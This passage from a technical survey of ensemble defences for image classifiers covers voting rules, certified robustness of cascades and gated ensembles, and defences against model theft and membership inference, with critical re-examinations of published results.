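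Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked ten conventionally trained networks with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and measured 22% accuracy with both subtractions but only 4% with the first alone. If both versions ended with the median, both must be wrong whenever most members agree on the same wrong class. Attacks on undefended networks usually fool most of the members, so the 18-point gap is surprising. Either the attack often scattered the votes without creating a majority, or it had trouble optimising against the full rule.

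The complete defence also gives each network several noisy versions of the image at different resolutions. Combining three such networks without adversarial training produced the headline figures of about 72% on CIFAR-10, measured on 128 images, and 48% on CIFAR-100.

Zhang and colleagues tested the single-network version that the designers had released. When they retrained its last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, the original attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was clearly too weak. Their own adaptive attacks also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.6%.

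In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes a bug he found that made the first version of this evaluation too harsh. The attack started each of up to 20 rounds from the previous round's altered image, so the perturbation could grow to 160/255. Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack, for a stronger model that combines all 54 layers of its network. This does not contradict the corrected evaluation, since both the model and the attack were different, but it is still less than half of the accuracy originally claimed.

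Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because the altered pictures look different to people too. He showed a lecture audience altered pictures of a house and the sea with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had. Two pictures are very little evidence, however, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some perturbations looked like the new class.

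### Run-off voting

An ordinary vote counts only each member's top-scoring class. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses more of each member's scores by following the ordinary vote with a second round, in which every member votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher.

Suppose nine members vote on a picture, and four choose cat, three dog and two fox. A plurality vote returns cat. A run-off eliminates fox, and the two members that chose it then vote for whichever of cat and dog they score higher. The table shows the second round if both score dog higher and if both score cat higher.

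| | First round | Second round, both score dog higher | Second round, both score cat higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Dog | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Fox | 2 | | |

If both score dog higher, dog wins by 5 to 4 and the second round reverses the result. The reversal helps only if the picture shows a dog. A member that wrongly voted for fox may be unreliable at choosing between a cat and a dog, and Rezaei and colleagues report slightly lower accuracy when nobody has tampered with the data.

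Run-off voting is mainly useful for certificates against poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training data rather than the picture. The operator sorts the training examples into separate groups and trains one ensemble member on each group, so adding or removing one example affects only one member. Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition.

In a plurality vote of 4 to 3, changing one member's vote from cat to dog reverses the result, so there is no guarantee against even one added or removed example. If cat wins the run-off by 6 to 3, the attacker has to change two votes to reverse it. Keeping cat out of the run-off also takes two changes, if ties go to cat, because both dog and fox have to overtake it.

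The attacker can also replace the runner-up. Suppose the three members that chose dog all score fox above cat. Fox would then beat cat by 5 to 4 in a second round, so changing one vote from dog to fox puts fox in second place and makes it win. The certificate therefore has to check every class that could reach the second round. If those three members score cat above fox instead, the attacker needs three changes to make fox win this way, and the prediction of cat provably survives the addition or removal of any one training example.

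When the second round reverses the first-round result by 5 votes to 4, changing one vote can restore it. Run-offs therefore strengthen the guarantee when the eliminated members support the winner, but not in every close election.

### How much the second round adds

The usual measure is the percentage of test images that the ensemble provably classifies correctly when an attacker adds or removes up to a given number of training examples. The table gives this percentage on CIFAR-10 for a scheme with overlapping groups and 4,000 members.

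| Examples added or removed | Plurality | Run-off |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 46.52 | 48.33 |
| Up to 20 | 37.56 | 40.71 |
| Up to 40 | 21.99 | 26.38 |
| Up to 50 | 15.79 | 20.52 |
| Up to 60 | 11.09 | 14.64 |

The largest gains from the second round were between three and five points across datasets and ways of grouping the examples. Against attackers who can change only a few examples, the gain was sometimes zero or slightly negative. Even the last row covers an attacker who changes only slightly more than 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

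Rezaei and colleagues also report gains of up to 27 points over the previous best method, but most of that comes from stronger members, each an average of up to 32 networks trained on the same group. When both systems used these members, the run-off beat the plurality vote by at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10, though the second round needs no extra training. With 250 groups, training the simplest version took about three hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 hours for the overlapping scheme.

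A certificate against poisoning does not protect against an altered test picture, because every member sees that picture. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, solve this for attackers who can change only a few features. They divide the features among the members instead of the training examples. On CIFAR-10, they trained 115 members that each saw about nine of a picture's 1,024 pixels. An attacker who controls one pixel can affect only one member, even by changing that pixel in every training picture and in the test picture.

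On CIFAR-10, a plurality vote guaranteed correct classification of at least half of the test pictures against changes to any 11 pixels. A run-off raised this to 13 pixels, and on MNIST it raised the figure from 9 to 12. Overall accuracy at these settings was 62.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.2% on MNIST, even though each member sees only a small part of the picture.

The attacker may change the chosen pixels by any amount but may not change any others. The usual ℓ∞ limit instead allows a small change to every pixel, which lets the attacker affect every ensemble member at once. The guarantee therefore does not cover an ordinary PGD attack, which needs a different kind of certificate. With only two classes, the run-off adds nothing because the second round would repeat the first.

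### Disagreement as a warning

All these rules try to reach the right answer despite disagreement. A defence can also treat disagreement as a sign of an attack, as fMTD does when it alerts the driver. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) uses disagreement this way to detect altered network traffic. Six classifiers of different types, including decision trees and a neural network, each assign probabilities to seven classes of traffic. AMDS measures how much these probabilities vary between the classifiers.

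Disagreement alone was not enough to detect attacks, so AMDS also uses the uncertainty of the combined prediction and the distance between the sample and ordinary traffic. Olukola and Rahimi scored each signal by how often a randomly chosen attacked sample looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 50% is no better than chance. The three signals scored between 13.8% and 54.9% separately, and the complete detector, which learns how to weight them, scored 94.2%. A score of 13.8% means that attacked traffic usually looked less suspicious than ordinary traffic on that signal, so an attack can weaken some signals.

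The detector also uses the distance signal to weight the vote. It estimates which of two broad kinds of attack is under way, then weights each classifier by the cube of its accuracy against that kind. A classifier with 90% accuracy gets about 3.4 times the weight of one with 60%. This raised accuracy by 30 points on one type of attack. But the estimate depends on the input, so an attacker can try to keep the distance signal on the wrong side of the threshold so that the system uses the wrong weights.

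To save computation, AMDS skips the detailed checks when confidence in the combined prediction exceeds 85% and disagreement is below 0.15. The second condition may have no effect, because with six classifiers and seven classes the published formula for disagreement gives at most about 0.12, even if each classifier is certain of a different class. Unless the system rescales this value first, any prediction above 85% confidence skips the checks.

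This would suit an attacker who can make all the classifiers confident of the same wrong class. The attacker can try to do this by pushing every classifier towards one chosen wrong class, as He and colleagues did with specialists+1. The attacker can also include a term in the loss for the distance from ordinary traffic, and so reduce that distance at the same time.

Olukola and Rahimi tested attackers who knew the whole design and report that 4.2% of these attacks succeeded. They note that they tried only two types of these attacks and that the result is not a guarantee.

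An example from speech recognition shows why the attacker should fix the target in advance. One defence transcribes a whole recording and also its first part alone, and treats the recording as adversarial if the two transcripts don't match. Its designers tried to fool both at once, with little success. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked both, by choosing a false sentence and pushing the full transcript towards it and the partial transcript towards its opening words. If they had pushed the partial transcript towards the current full transcript, which keeps changing during the attack, the two aims could have conflicted. The defence can also choose the cut-off point at random, so they made the transcripts match at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording. The transcripts then matched at the points in between as well.

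## Proving that a selecting ensemble is robust

A certificate covers every permitted perturbation of one input, including those that no attack has tried. For a classifier F, an input x and a limit ε, it is a proof that

F(x′) = F(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A certification method tries to prove robustness separately for each input, often by computing bounds on how far the network's scores can move. If the bounds are loose, it may find no proof even though the classifier is robust at that input. The method is sound if it never certifies an input at which the classifier is not robust.

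A certified label may still be wrong, so researchers report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate. If an attack reduces accuracy below this figure, some of the certificates must be false.

### Why the chosen member's certificate is not enough

An ensemble that picks one member computes F(x) = fₛ₍ₓ₎(x), where s(x) is the selector's choice. Suppose the selector picks member A for a picture of a cat, and A has a certificate for "cat". No permitted perturbation can change A's answer, but one may make the selector pick B, and A's certificate contains no information about B. A certificate for the ensemble therefore has to prove the condition for a secure selector, with y for the right label:

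fₛ₍ₓ′₎(x′) = y for every permitted x′

Two simpler conditions are each enough to guarantee this:

- The selector has a certificate that its choice cannot change, and the member it picks has a certificate for y.
- Every member that the selector could pick within the limit has a certificate for y at x.

If the selector could pick only A, C or D from a pool of five models, certificates for "cat" from those three are enough to prove the ensemble robust, even though the choice may change, so B and E don't need certificates.

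An ensemble can also be robust without meeting either condition. Member B may be wrong on some altered pictures, as long as the selector never picks it for those. Proving this requires analysing the selector and the members together.

Choosing between certificates is safe when they all apply to the same classifier. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies several certification methods to one model and keeps the largest certified radius, which is valid because all the proofs concern the same function. Using certificates to choose between different models can be unsafe.

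### Cascades

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) built a cascade of networks. They had found that training networks to have good certificates restricted them so much that many of their filters became zero. They therefore trained a sequence of networks, each on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. The cascade runs the networks in order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate. If none has one, it returns the last network's answer.

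This seemed to work well. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, the reported certified accuracy rose from 53.89% for a single residual network to 63.59% for the cascade, although accuracy on unaltered images fell from 68.28% to 64.07%.

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang et al., 2022) proves that the cascade's certificates can be false even when every member's certificates are true. The counterexample needs only two members. In this version, inputs are points on a line, and the attacker can move an input by at most 1 and wants to change the label of a cat at x = 0. Member A labels everything to the right of −0.3 as a dog, and member B labels everything to the left of 1.5 as a cat. A member has a certificate wherever its boundary is more than 1 away.

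| Input | A, which goes first | B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | Dog, no certificate | Cat, certificate | Cat, certificate |
| x′ = 0.8 | Dog, certificate | Cat, no certificate | Dog, certificate |

The input at 0 is only 0.3 from A's boundary, so the cascade passes it to B, which labels it correctly. The input at 0.8 is 1.1 from A's boundary, so the cascade returns A's wrong label. The two inputs are less than 1 apart, yet the cascade certifies different labels for them. B's certificate at 0 is correct, since B would still output "cat" at 0.8, but the cascade does not use B there.

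### CasA: moving the certificates around

The example also shows which members an attacker can exploit. If A has a certificate for "dog" at x′, then A also answers "dog" at x, because x is within the limit of x′. A member can therefore give a certified wrong answer only if it already disagrees with the cascade at x. The last member is an exception, because it answers without a certificate when none of the others finds one.

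Mangal and colleagues' attack, CasA, goes through these members one at a time. It uses PGD to make the target member more confident in its wrong label while pushing all earlier members towards equal scores for every class, so that they lose their certificates. When the target is the last member, any wrong label is enough. CasA uses confidence as a substitute for distance from the boundary because running the certification method at every step takes far longer.

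The researchers attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues released. The table shows some of the results as percentages. A false certificate here means that the cascade classified an input correctly and certified it, but CasA found an adversarial example within the limit.

| Data, network and limit | Best single member, certified | Cascade, claimed certified | False certificates | Cascade under CasA |
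|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 95.54 | 96.33 | 88.71 | 11.17 |
| MNIST, small, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56.21 | 65.41 | 88.87 | 7.67 |
| MNIST, large, ℓ2 1.58 | 43.96 | 74.50 | 51.95 | 35.81 |
| CIFAR-10, large, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 10.47 | 58.15 |
| CIFAR-10, small, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 20.58 | 28.32 | 16.00 | 23.79 |
| CIFAR-10, large, ℓ2 36/255 | 50.26 | 58.72 | 2.70 | 57.17 |

Mangal and colleagues summarise the first row as 11% accuracy against a claimed 97% for the cascade, although their table gives 96.33%. The result in the second row is worse, and accuracy fell further, to 4.93%, when they used the real certification method in that attack instead of the substitute.

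The MNIST cascades probably did so badly because the later members trained only on the few digits that earlier members had not certified. The first member alone certified about 95% of the digits at a limit of 0.1. A plain vote of all six members in the first row was right on only 61.68% of unaltered digits, so the later members must often have been wrong. An attacker only has to stop the first member from certifying its answer. The cascade then discards that answer, even though it is still right, and uses the later members instead.

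In seven of the researchers' 15 comparisons, all on MNIST, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best member, though they write that this was almost always the case. The cascade is certainly less robust than the single network in those seven, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound. In the other eight, including all seven on CIFAR-10, the bounds do not show which is more robust. The cascade's certificates are unsound in all 15.

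A cascade still has a valid certificate at x if every member labels x correctly and the last member has a certificate there. Any member with a certificate at x′ must then give the right label, and if no member has one, the last member still answers correctly. This condition is sound, but it defeats the purpose of a cascade, which is to use later members where earlier ones fail.

Another way is to require the first member to be robust within 2ε of x. It is then also robust within ε of every x′ the attacker can reach, so the cascade will keep using it as long as the method can find those proofs. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) uses similarly enlarged neighbourhoods to analyse cascades whose members can abstain. Its theorem bounds the expected error over all inputs but does not certify each input separately, so it is compatible with the counterexample.

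### Certifying the selector too

Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, designed an architecture that meets the first of the two conditions. It combines an accurate "core" network that has no certificates with a smaller network that does. A selector s(x), equal to 0 or 1, decides which one answers:

F(x) = s(x) · f_certify(x) + (1 − s(x)) · f_core(x)

The ensemble's answer has a certificate only if the selector provably keeps choosing the certified network and that network provably keeps its label.

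Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extended this design to large images with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the label cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Since the system estimates the probabilities from a sample, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

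Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that the certified network classifies 99% of noisy copies as "cat" and the remaining 1% as one other class. The network's radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. If the selector chooses this network on only 80% of the copies, the choice has a radius of 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. The ensemble is certified only up to the smaller radius, 0.42, because a larger perturbation might send the image to the core network.

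The selector of Horváth and colleagues chooses the certified network when the entropy of its output is below a threshold. If the selector's choices on the noisy copies of the input do not clearly favour one network, the system returns the label that both networks agree on, or abstains if they disagree. When the selector chooses the core network, the answer has no certificate.

The next table gives ImageNet results, in per cent, for an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. The last column shows how often the selector provably kept choosing the certified network.

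| Entropy threshold | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Certified choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core network only) | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 35.8 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 39.2 | 62.8 |
| 1.0 (certified network only) | 57.2 | 42.2 | 100.0 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the certified network was provably right on 89% of the images the selector provably sent to it (28.2 out of 31.8). It was provably right on only 42.2% of all images, so the selector is good at finding images this network can handle.

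Compared with the certified network alone, the ensemble gains almost 23 points of accuracy on ordinary images but no robustness, and its certified accuracy falls by 14 points. An attacker could probably fool the undefended core network on most images without a certificate. The trade-off may still suit an operator who can treat uncertified answers more cautiously.

### Smoothing the whole ensemble

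Smoothing can also remove the need to certify the selector separately. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) proves that the usual certified radius applies to an ensemble with input-dependent weights if the system smooths the combined classifier. To do this, the system adds noise to the input, the ensemble computes both its weights and its answer from each noisy copy, and the system counts the final labels.

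If 90% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat", it doesn't matter which members produced those labels. The proof treats everything between the noisy input and the label as one function, so it also covers all-or-nothing selectors and cascades. But the system has to draw new noise for the selector as well as for the members. If it used the original picture to choose a member and then smoothed only that member, the certificate would again not cover the choice of member.

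A similar mistake is possible with a single network. Horváth and colleagues note that methods that choose smoothing settings separately for each input have often lost their statistical guarantees. The settings depend on the input, so an attacker may be able to change them.

The main drawbacks are extra computation and lower accuracy. Every noisy copy has to go through the selector and the chosen members, which all have to work well on noisy images. Horváth and colleagues avoid both requirements for the core network by running it only once, on the original image.

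*CEAR* (2026) compares two ways of combining the members of a smoothed ensemble: a geometric median, which limits the influence of outliers, and a weighted rule, which gives reliable members more influence. The median often worked better at small radii, where the members mostly agreed, and the weighted rule at larger ones. In one test with σ = 1.00, the weighted rule's certified accuracy fell from 30% at a radius of 0.50 to 8% at 2.00. *CertMoE* (2026) applies smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models, using a method that takes the routing into account.

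### Votes with certificates

Mangal and colleagues also propose a voting rule that needs only each member's label and certificate. Each member has a fixed weight, and the ensemble predicts the label with the largest total weight, whether or not its votes come with certificates. Unlike in a cascade, certificates cannot affect the prediction and only help to show that it is safe.

Let V₁(j) be the total weight of the members that have a certificate for class j, and V₀ the total weight of all members without a certificate. The vote for y has a valid certificate if

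V₁(y) > V₀ + V₁(j) for every other class j

Members with a certificate cannot change their votes within the limit. In the worst case, all the others switch to the strongest rival, and the condition ensures that y still wins. Run-off voting uses the same kind of worst-case count against poisoned training data, but here the count covers altered test inputs.

The table applies the rule to five members with a weight of 0.2 each. "Cat" wins the vote in every row.

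| Certificates for cat | Certificates for other classes | No certificate | Condition | Vote certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 for dog | 1 | 0.6 > 0.2 + 0.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 for dog | 2, both voting cat | 0.4 > 0.4 + 0.2 | No |
| 2 | 1 each for dog, fox and bird | 0 | 0.4 > 0 + 0.2 | Yes |

In the second row, "cat" wins by 4 to 1, but an attacker might change the votes of the two members without certificates and make "dog" win by 3 to 2. The third row shows that the winner's certified weight need not exceed all the remaining weight. Two votes are enough there because the attacker cannot change the other three, which are split between different classes.

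Such a vote could in principle have a higher certified accuracy than any of its members. Suppose each of three members is right and has a certificate on 50 of 100 pictures, and each of the first 75 pictures is covered by two members. The vote then has a certified accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for each member.

Real members did not overlap in this way. In 23 settings, voting with equal or learned weights never gave a higher certified accuracy than the best single member. With the six cascade members from the first row of the CasA table, an equal vote had a certified accuracy of 0.01%, because those members had learned to cover different digits. Learned weights gave the first member 99.6% of the vote, so the vote just reproduced that member. Independently trained members instead had certificates on mostly the same pictures, so an equal vote was slightly worse than the best member on MNIST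 and up to nine points worse on CIFAR-10.

### Weights that change with the input

The same argument works for adaptive voting if the operator can bound the weights. Suppose that, for every permitted x′, the weight of member i stays between lᵢ and uᵢ and all the weights add up to 1. Let C be the set of members with a certificate for y. The weight of y cannot fall below

L = max( Σ lᵢ over members in C, 1 − Σ uᵢ over members not in C )

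A rival class j can receive at most the sum of uᵢ over the members without a certificate and those with a certificate for j. If L exceeds this sum for every rival, the prediction cannot change.

With fixed weights, lᵢ = uᵢ and this rule reduces to that of Mangal and colleagues. The general rule also covers both conditions for choosing a single member. If the selector provably keeps choosing the same member in C, that member's weight has a lower bound of 1, so L is 1. If the choice can change but only between members in C, the weight of every member outside C has an upper bound of 0, so L is again 1.

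A simple gate shows how to find the bounds. With two experts, a softmax gate gives the first a weight of

p₁(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = (s₁ − s₂) · x

An ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can change d by at most ε‖s₁ − s₂‖. If d is 2, ‖s₁ − s₂‖ is 10 and ε is 0.1, d stays between 1 and 3, so p₁ stays between 0.73 and 0.95. If the experts vote and only the first has a certificate for "cat", then "cat" keeps at least 0.73 of the weight and any other class gets at most 0.27, so the ensemble still predicts "cat" whatever the second expert does. At ε = 0.2, d can fall to 0, so the weights can become equal and the proof fails.

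This calculation is easy because the gate takes the picture itself as input. A gate deeper in a network takes the output of earlier layers, so the proof must first bound how much that output can change. If the experts give scores instead of votes, the proof also needs a lower bound mᵢ on each expert's margin for y over j. The prediction is safe if Σ wᵢmᵢ is positive for every rival j and every set of weights within the bounds. Near a switching point, a sparse gate can give either expert all the weight, so both experts need positive margins there.

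### Certifying the members together

Counting certificates can miss robust ensembles, because two members may each be vulnerable at x without any single perturbation fooling both. In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) therefore analyse the members together. They average the members' outputs, which amounts to adding one more linear layer, and certify the result as a single network.

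They also consider an ensemble that answers only when all members agree and otherwise rejects the picture. A certificate for the average guarantees that this ensemble never accepts a wrong label within the limit. If the right class has a higher average score than a wrong class, at least one member must also score the right class higher, so the members cannot all choose that wrong class. The attacker may still be able to make the ensemble reject the picture.

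Jonas and Evans trained ensemble members with different strengths on MNIST, at an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.1. In the largest ensemble, they trained each of ten members to resist attacks on a different digit. The member for the digit 3 had a certified accuracy of 84.2% on threes but 8.5% over all digits. The table shows the best results for each ensemble size.

| Members | Certified accuracy of the average |
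|---|---|
| 1, trained on all digits | 72.7% |
| 2 | 78.1% |
| 5 | 85.3% |
| 10 | 85.6% |

When the ten members had to agree, they misclassified only 0.1% of unaltered digits but rejected 9.7%. Counting individual certificates proved almost nothing for a majority vote of five members. Each member had learned to protect only two of the ten digits, so three of them rarely had a certificate for the same picture.

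These gains are relative to a weak baseline. Wong and colleagues' single networks had certified accuracies of 95% or more on MNIST at the same limit, well above the ten-member average. The joint method may still be useful with stronger members, but these experiments don't test that.

### How hard the general problem is

The defender of a random ensemble wants to know its expected error as well as whether the label can change. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* examines whether an attacker who commits first to a random mixture of attacks can raise the average error to a given threshold, even when the defender replies with the best classifier. Each attack fixes one perturbation for every test picture.

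Finding a single perturbation that fools every classifier in an ensemble is NP-hard. The proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether some input within given ranges makes a neural network's outputs fall within given ranges. For each end of each range, the researchers build a small classifier that errs exactly when the input satisfies that limit. One perturbation can fool all these classifiers exactly when the required input exists, so a fast general method for finding shared perturbations would also solve the original problem. The result concerns the worst case, so particular ensembles may still be easy to verify.

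The attacker never needs more than (n + 1)^M attacks for n pictures and M classifiers. This is because an attack can fool each classifier on any number of pictures from 0 to n, and two attacks with the same counts for every classifier are interchangeable. The limit is 5³ = 125 for four pictures and three classifiers, and about 10¹⁵ for 1,000 pictures and five classifiers.

The researchers tested their method mostly on three classifiers and four pictures at a time, reduced to between 6 × 6 and 10 × 10 pixels. An optimisation solver finished most of these cases within a few minutes. On traffic signs, it took 17 seconds when total pixel changes were limited to 0.01, but found no answer within two hours with a limit of 0.1. Most of the successful proofs also used an error threshold of 100%, so they show only that no attack fools all three classifiers on all four pictures.

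## Selection as a defence against model theft and membership inference

Some attackers want to copy the model or learn about its training data rather than cause a wrong answer. In model theft, the attacker sends inputs to a model, records its answers and uses both to train a copy, called a clone. The clone can replace a paid service or serve as the substitute model in a transfer attack. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, a positive answer reveals that the person in the record was a patient there.

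Selectors can help against both model theft and membership inference. One design gives inconsistent answers to an attacker trying to copy the model, and another keeps queries about a training record away from the models trained on it.

### Members that disagree on unfamiliar pictures

A thief usually lacks the original training data and has to send the classifier other pictures. The KnockoffNets attack, for example, can steal a CIFAR-10 classifier by sending it pictures from CIFAR-100. The probabilities the classifier returns show where its boundaries lie, even though the pictures are of other things. A clone made this way reached 85.39% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.83% for the original.

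Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, try to make such answers useless. They train the five members of their ensemble, EDM, to agree on familiar pictures and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The training loss is

(mean cross-entropy on the training data) + λ · log Σ exp(cos(fₐ(x̃), f_b(x̃)))

where x̃ is a picture from a separate, unlabelled collection and the sum covers every pair of members. The cosine is 1 when two members give the same probabilities and 0 when they give no probability to the same class. If one member outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) and another (0.1, 0.9, 0), it is about 0.22. The second term is a smooth stand-in for the similarity of the most alike pair, so training pushes all the members apart.

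A selector then picks one member for each query. It uses a small hash network trained on an unrelated, secret task, which for CIFAR-10 was reading house numbers. The network classifies the picture as a digit, and the system combines the digit with a high or low confidence level to get one of 20 hash values. The remainder after dividing the hash by five determines the member. If the network classifies a picture of a truck as a 3 with confidence 0.90, the hash is 7, the remainder is 2 and the third member answers. With confidence 0.40, the hash would be 6 and the second member would answer.

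The choice of member hardly matters on familiar pictures, and EDM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.35%. But two similar unfamiliar pictures may go to different members and get different labels. A clone that cannot predict the hash can at best learn a blend of the members' answers, and training has made those answers as different as possible.

The selector also has to choose the same member for slightly altered copies of a picture. Otherwise a thief could change a few pixels, reach another member and average the answers. Choosing a member at random for each query would make averaging even easier, because the thief could just repeat the same query.

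### How well the clones work

The table gives clone accuracy in per cent when the system returns full probabilities. In the first three columns, the attacker used KnockoffNets with 50,000 queries. The ordinary ensemble has the same number of members as EDM, but they were not trained to disagree.

| Target | Undefended | Ordinary ensemble | EDM | EDM, averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.18 | 88.04 | 51.34 | 72.00 |
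| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 34.76 | 30.11 | 15.28 | 15.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39 | 84.25 | 68.50 | 63.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.04 | 50.44 | 41.16 | 50.98 |
| Flowers-17 | 69.85 | 54.78 | 30.15 | 54.78 |

Selection alone does little except on Flowers-17, so most of the protection comes from training the members to disagree. The CIFAR results may overstate the defence's effectiveness, because the members learned to disagree on pictures from Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets.

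The last column shows Kariyappa and colleagues' own adaptive attack. For each picture, the thief sends five copies with random rotations, shifts and colour changes and uses the average of the answers as the label, which takes five times as many queries. The selector often sends the copies to the same member, as intended, but on CIFAR-100 the attack still recovers about 83% of the accuracy that the clone lost to the defence. The researchers call EDM effective against adaptive attacks because the clones remain less accurate than those of an undefended model, but on CIFAR-100 the difference is only two points.

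A thief can also choose a different attack for each target. Two other attacks in the same tests alter a few real examples of the task, so the ensemble's members mostly agree on the queries. Against EDM, one of these attacks produced a FashionMNIST clone with 74.17% accuracy, slightly above the 73.28% of the best clone of the undefended model. If the thief always uses the most successful attack, EDM lowers clone accuracy by about 17 points on CIFAR-10, 15 on Flowers-17, 11 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-100. The headline reduction of 39.7 points is for KnockoffNets on Flowers-17, before averaging.

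### When the thief has familiar data

EDM can confuse a thief only on inputs where its members disagree, and they have to agree wherever honest users need correct answers. A thief who queries it with images similar to the training data would therefore get consistent labels. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls attacks that use such images the most straightforward form of extraction.

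Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, argue that defenders can no longer assume that thieves' queries will be unfamiliar to the model, because developers train modern models on large, varied public datasets and thieves may have similar data. Their defence trains models of different designs to match the original on ordinary data but be hard to imitate on transformed versions of that data. It then averages the models' outputs rather than selecting among them.

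*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) relies on the same assumption. Its earlier defence detects unfamiliar queries and deliberately answers them wrongly. EDM outperformed it on four of the five datasets against KnockoffNets, but familiar queries would get past both defences.

Later measurements of attacks on EDM are hard to find. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) cites a theoretical argument that extraction is inevitable even for randomised defences that return only labels, because any reasonably accurate model leaks information about itself. That argument does not establish how many queries a particular theft would take.

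### Split-AI: asking only the models that never saw the record

Membership inference works because models usually behave differently on their training data, for example by giving more confident answers. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) presents SELENA, a two-stage defence designed to hide this difference.

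The first stage, Split-AI, trains K members on overlapping parts of the data. For each record, the operator randomly picks L members that will not train on it. When a query exactly matches a training record, the system averages the outputs of that record's L members. If there is no match, it picks a training record at random and uses that record's L members.

With K = 5 and L = 2, three training records A, B and C might be arranged as follows. Record D is not in the training data.

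| Query | Members trained on it | Members that answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| D | None | One of the three pairs above, at random |

Suppose members give A's label a probability of 0.99 if they trained on A and 0.70 if they did not. An average of all five would be about 0.87 with A in the training data and 0.70 without it, a difference an attacker could detect. Split-AI returns 0.70 in both cases. Tang and colleagues prove that an attacker who queries the exact record once can do no better than guess.

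The proof does not cover other queries. If the attacker changes one pixel of A, the system finds no match and picks a pair at random. Two of the three pairs consist of members that trained on A, so the answer is likely to be 0.99. The attacker can also repeat a query, since A always gets the same answer while D's answer depends on the pair. Five queries about D would all use the same pair with probability 1/81, so five identical answers suggest that the queried record was in the training data.

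### Why SELENA trains a second model

The second stage removes the selector before deployment. The operator runs Split-AI once on each training record, then trains a new model on the same records with Split-AI's outputs as the labels, which is a form of distillation. Users can query only the new model, which gives the same answer every time and has no matching step for an attacker to exploit. The new model also takes less computation to run than Split-AI, and the operator can delete Split-AI's component models.

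Tang and colleagues tested both stages with K = 25 and L = 10 on shopping records (Purchase100), hospital records (Texas100) and CIFAR-100. The table shows the percentage of cases in which attackers correctly judged whether a record was in the training data. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. The altered records differ from the originals by one feature or one pixel.

| | Undefended, best attack | Split-AI, exact record | Split-AI, altered record | SELENA, best attack |
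|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 67.3 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| Texas100 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.8 | 50.8 | 66.0 | 58.3 |

The most effective attack on SELENA for CIFAR-100 was adaptive. The attacker already knew half of the training records, built a separate Split-AI from them and used it to estimate the labels that SELENA's final model was trained on. The defence reduced classification accuracy by 3.9 points on Purchase100 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100, but did not reduce it on Texas100.

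### A leak through similar records

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, object to averaging an attack's success over all records, because a system that revealed whether one particular person was in its data but protected everyone else would score almost perfectly. They therefore measure attacks on the records most likely to leak, and count how many training records an attacker identifies while wrongly flagging at most one in 1,000 records from outside the training data.

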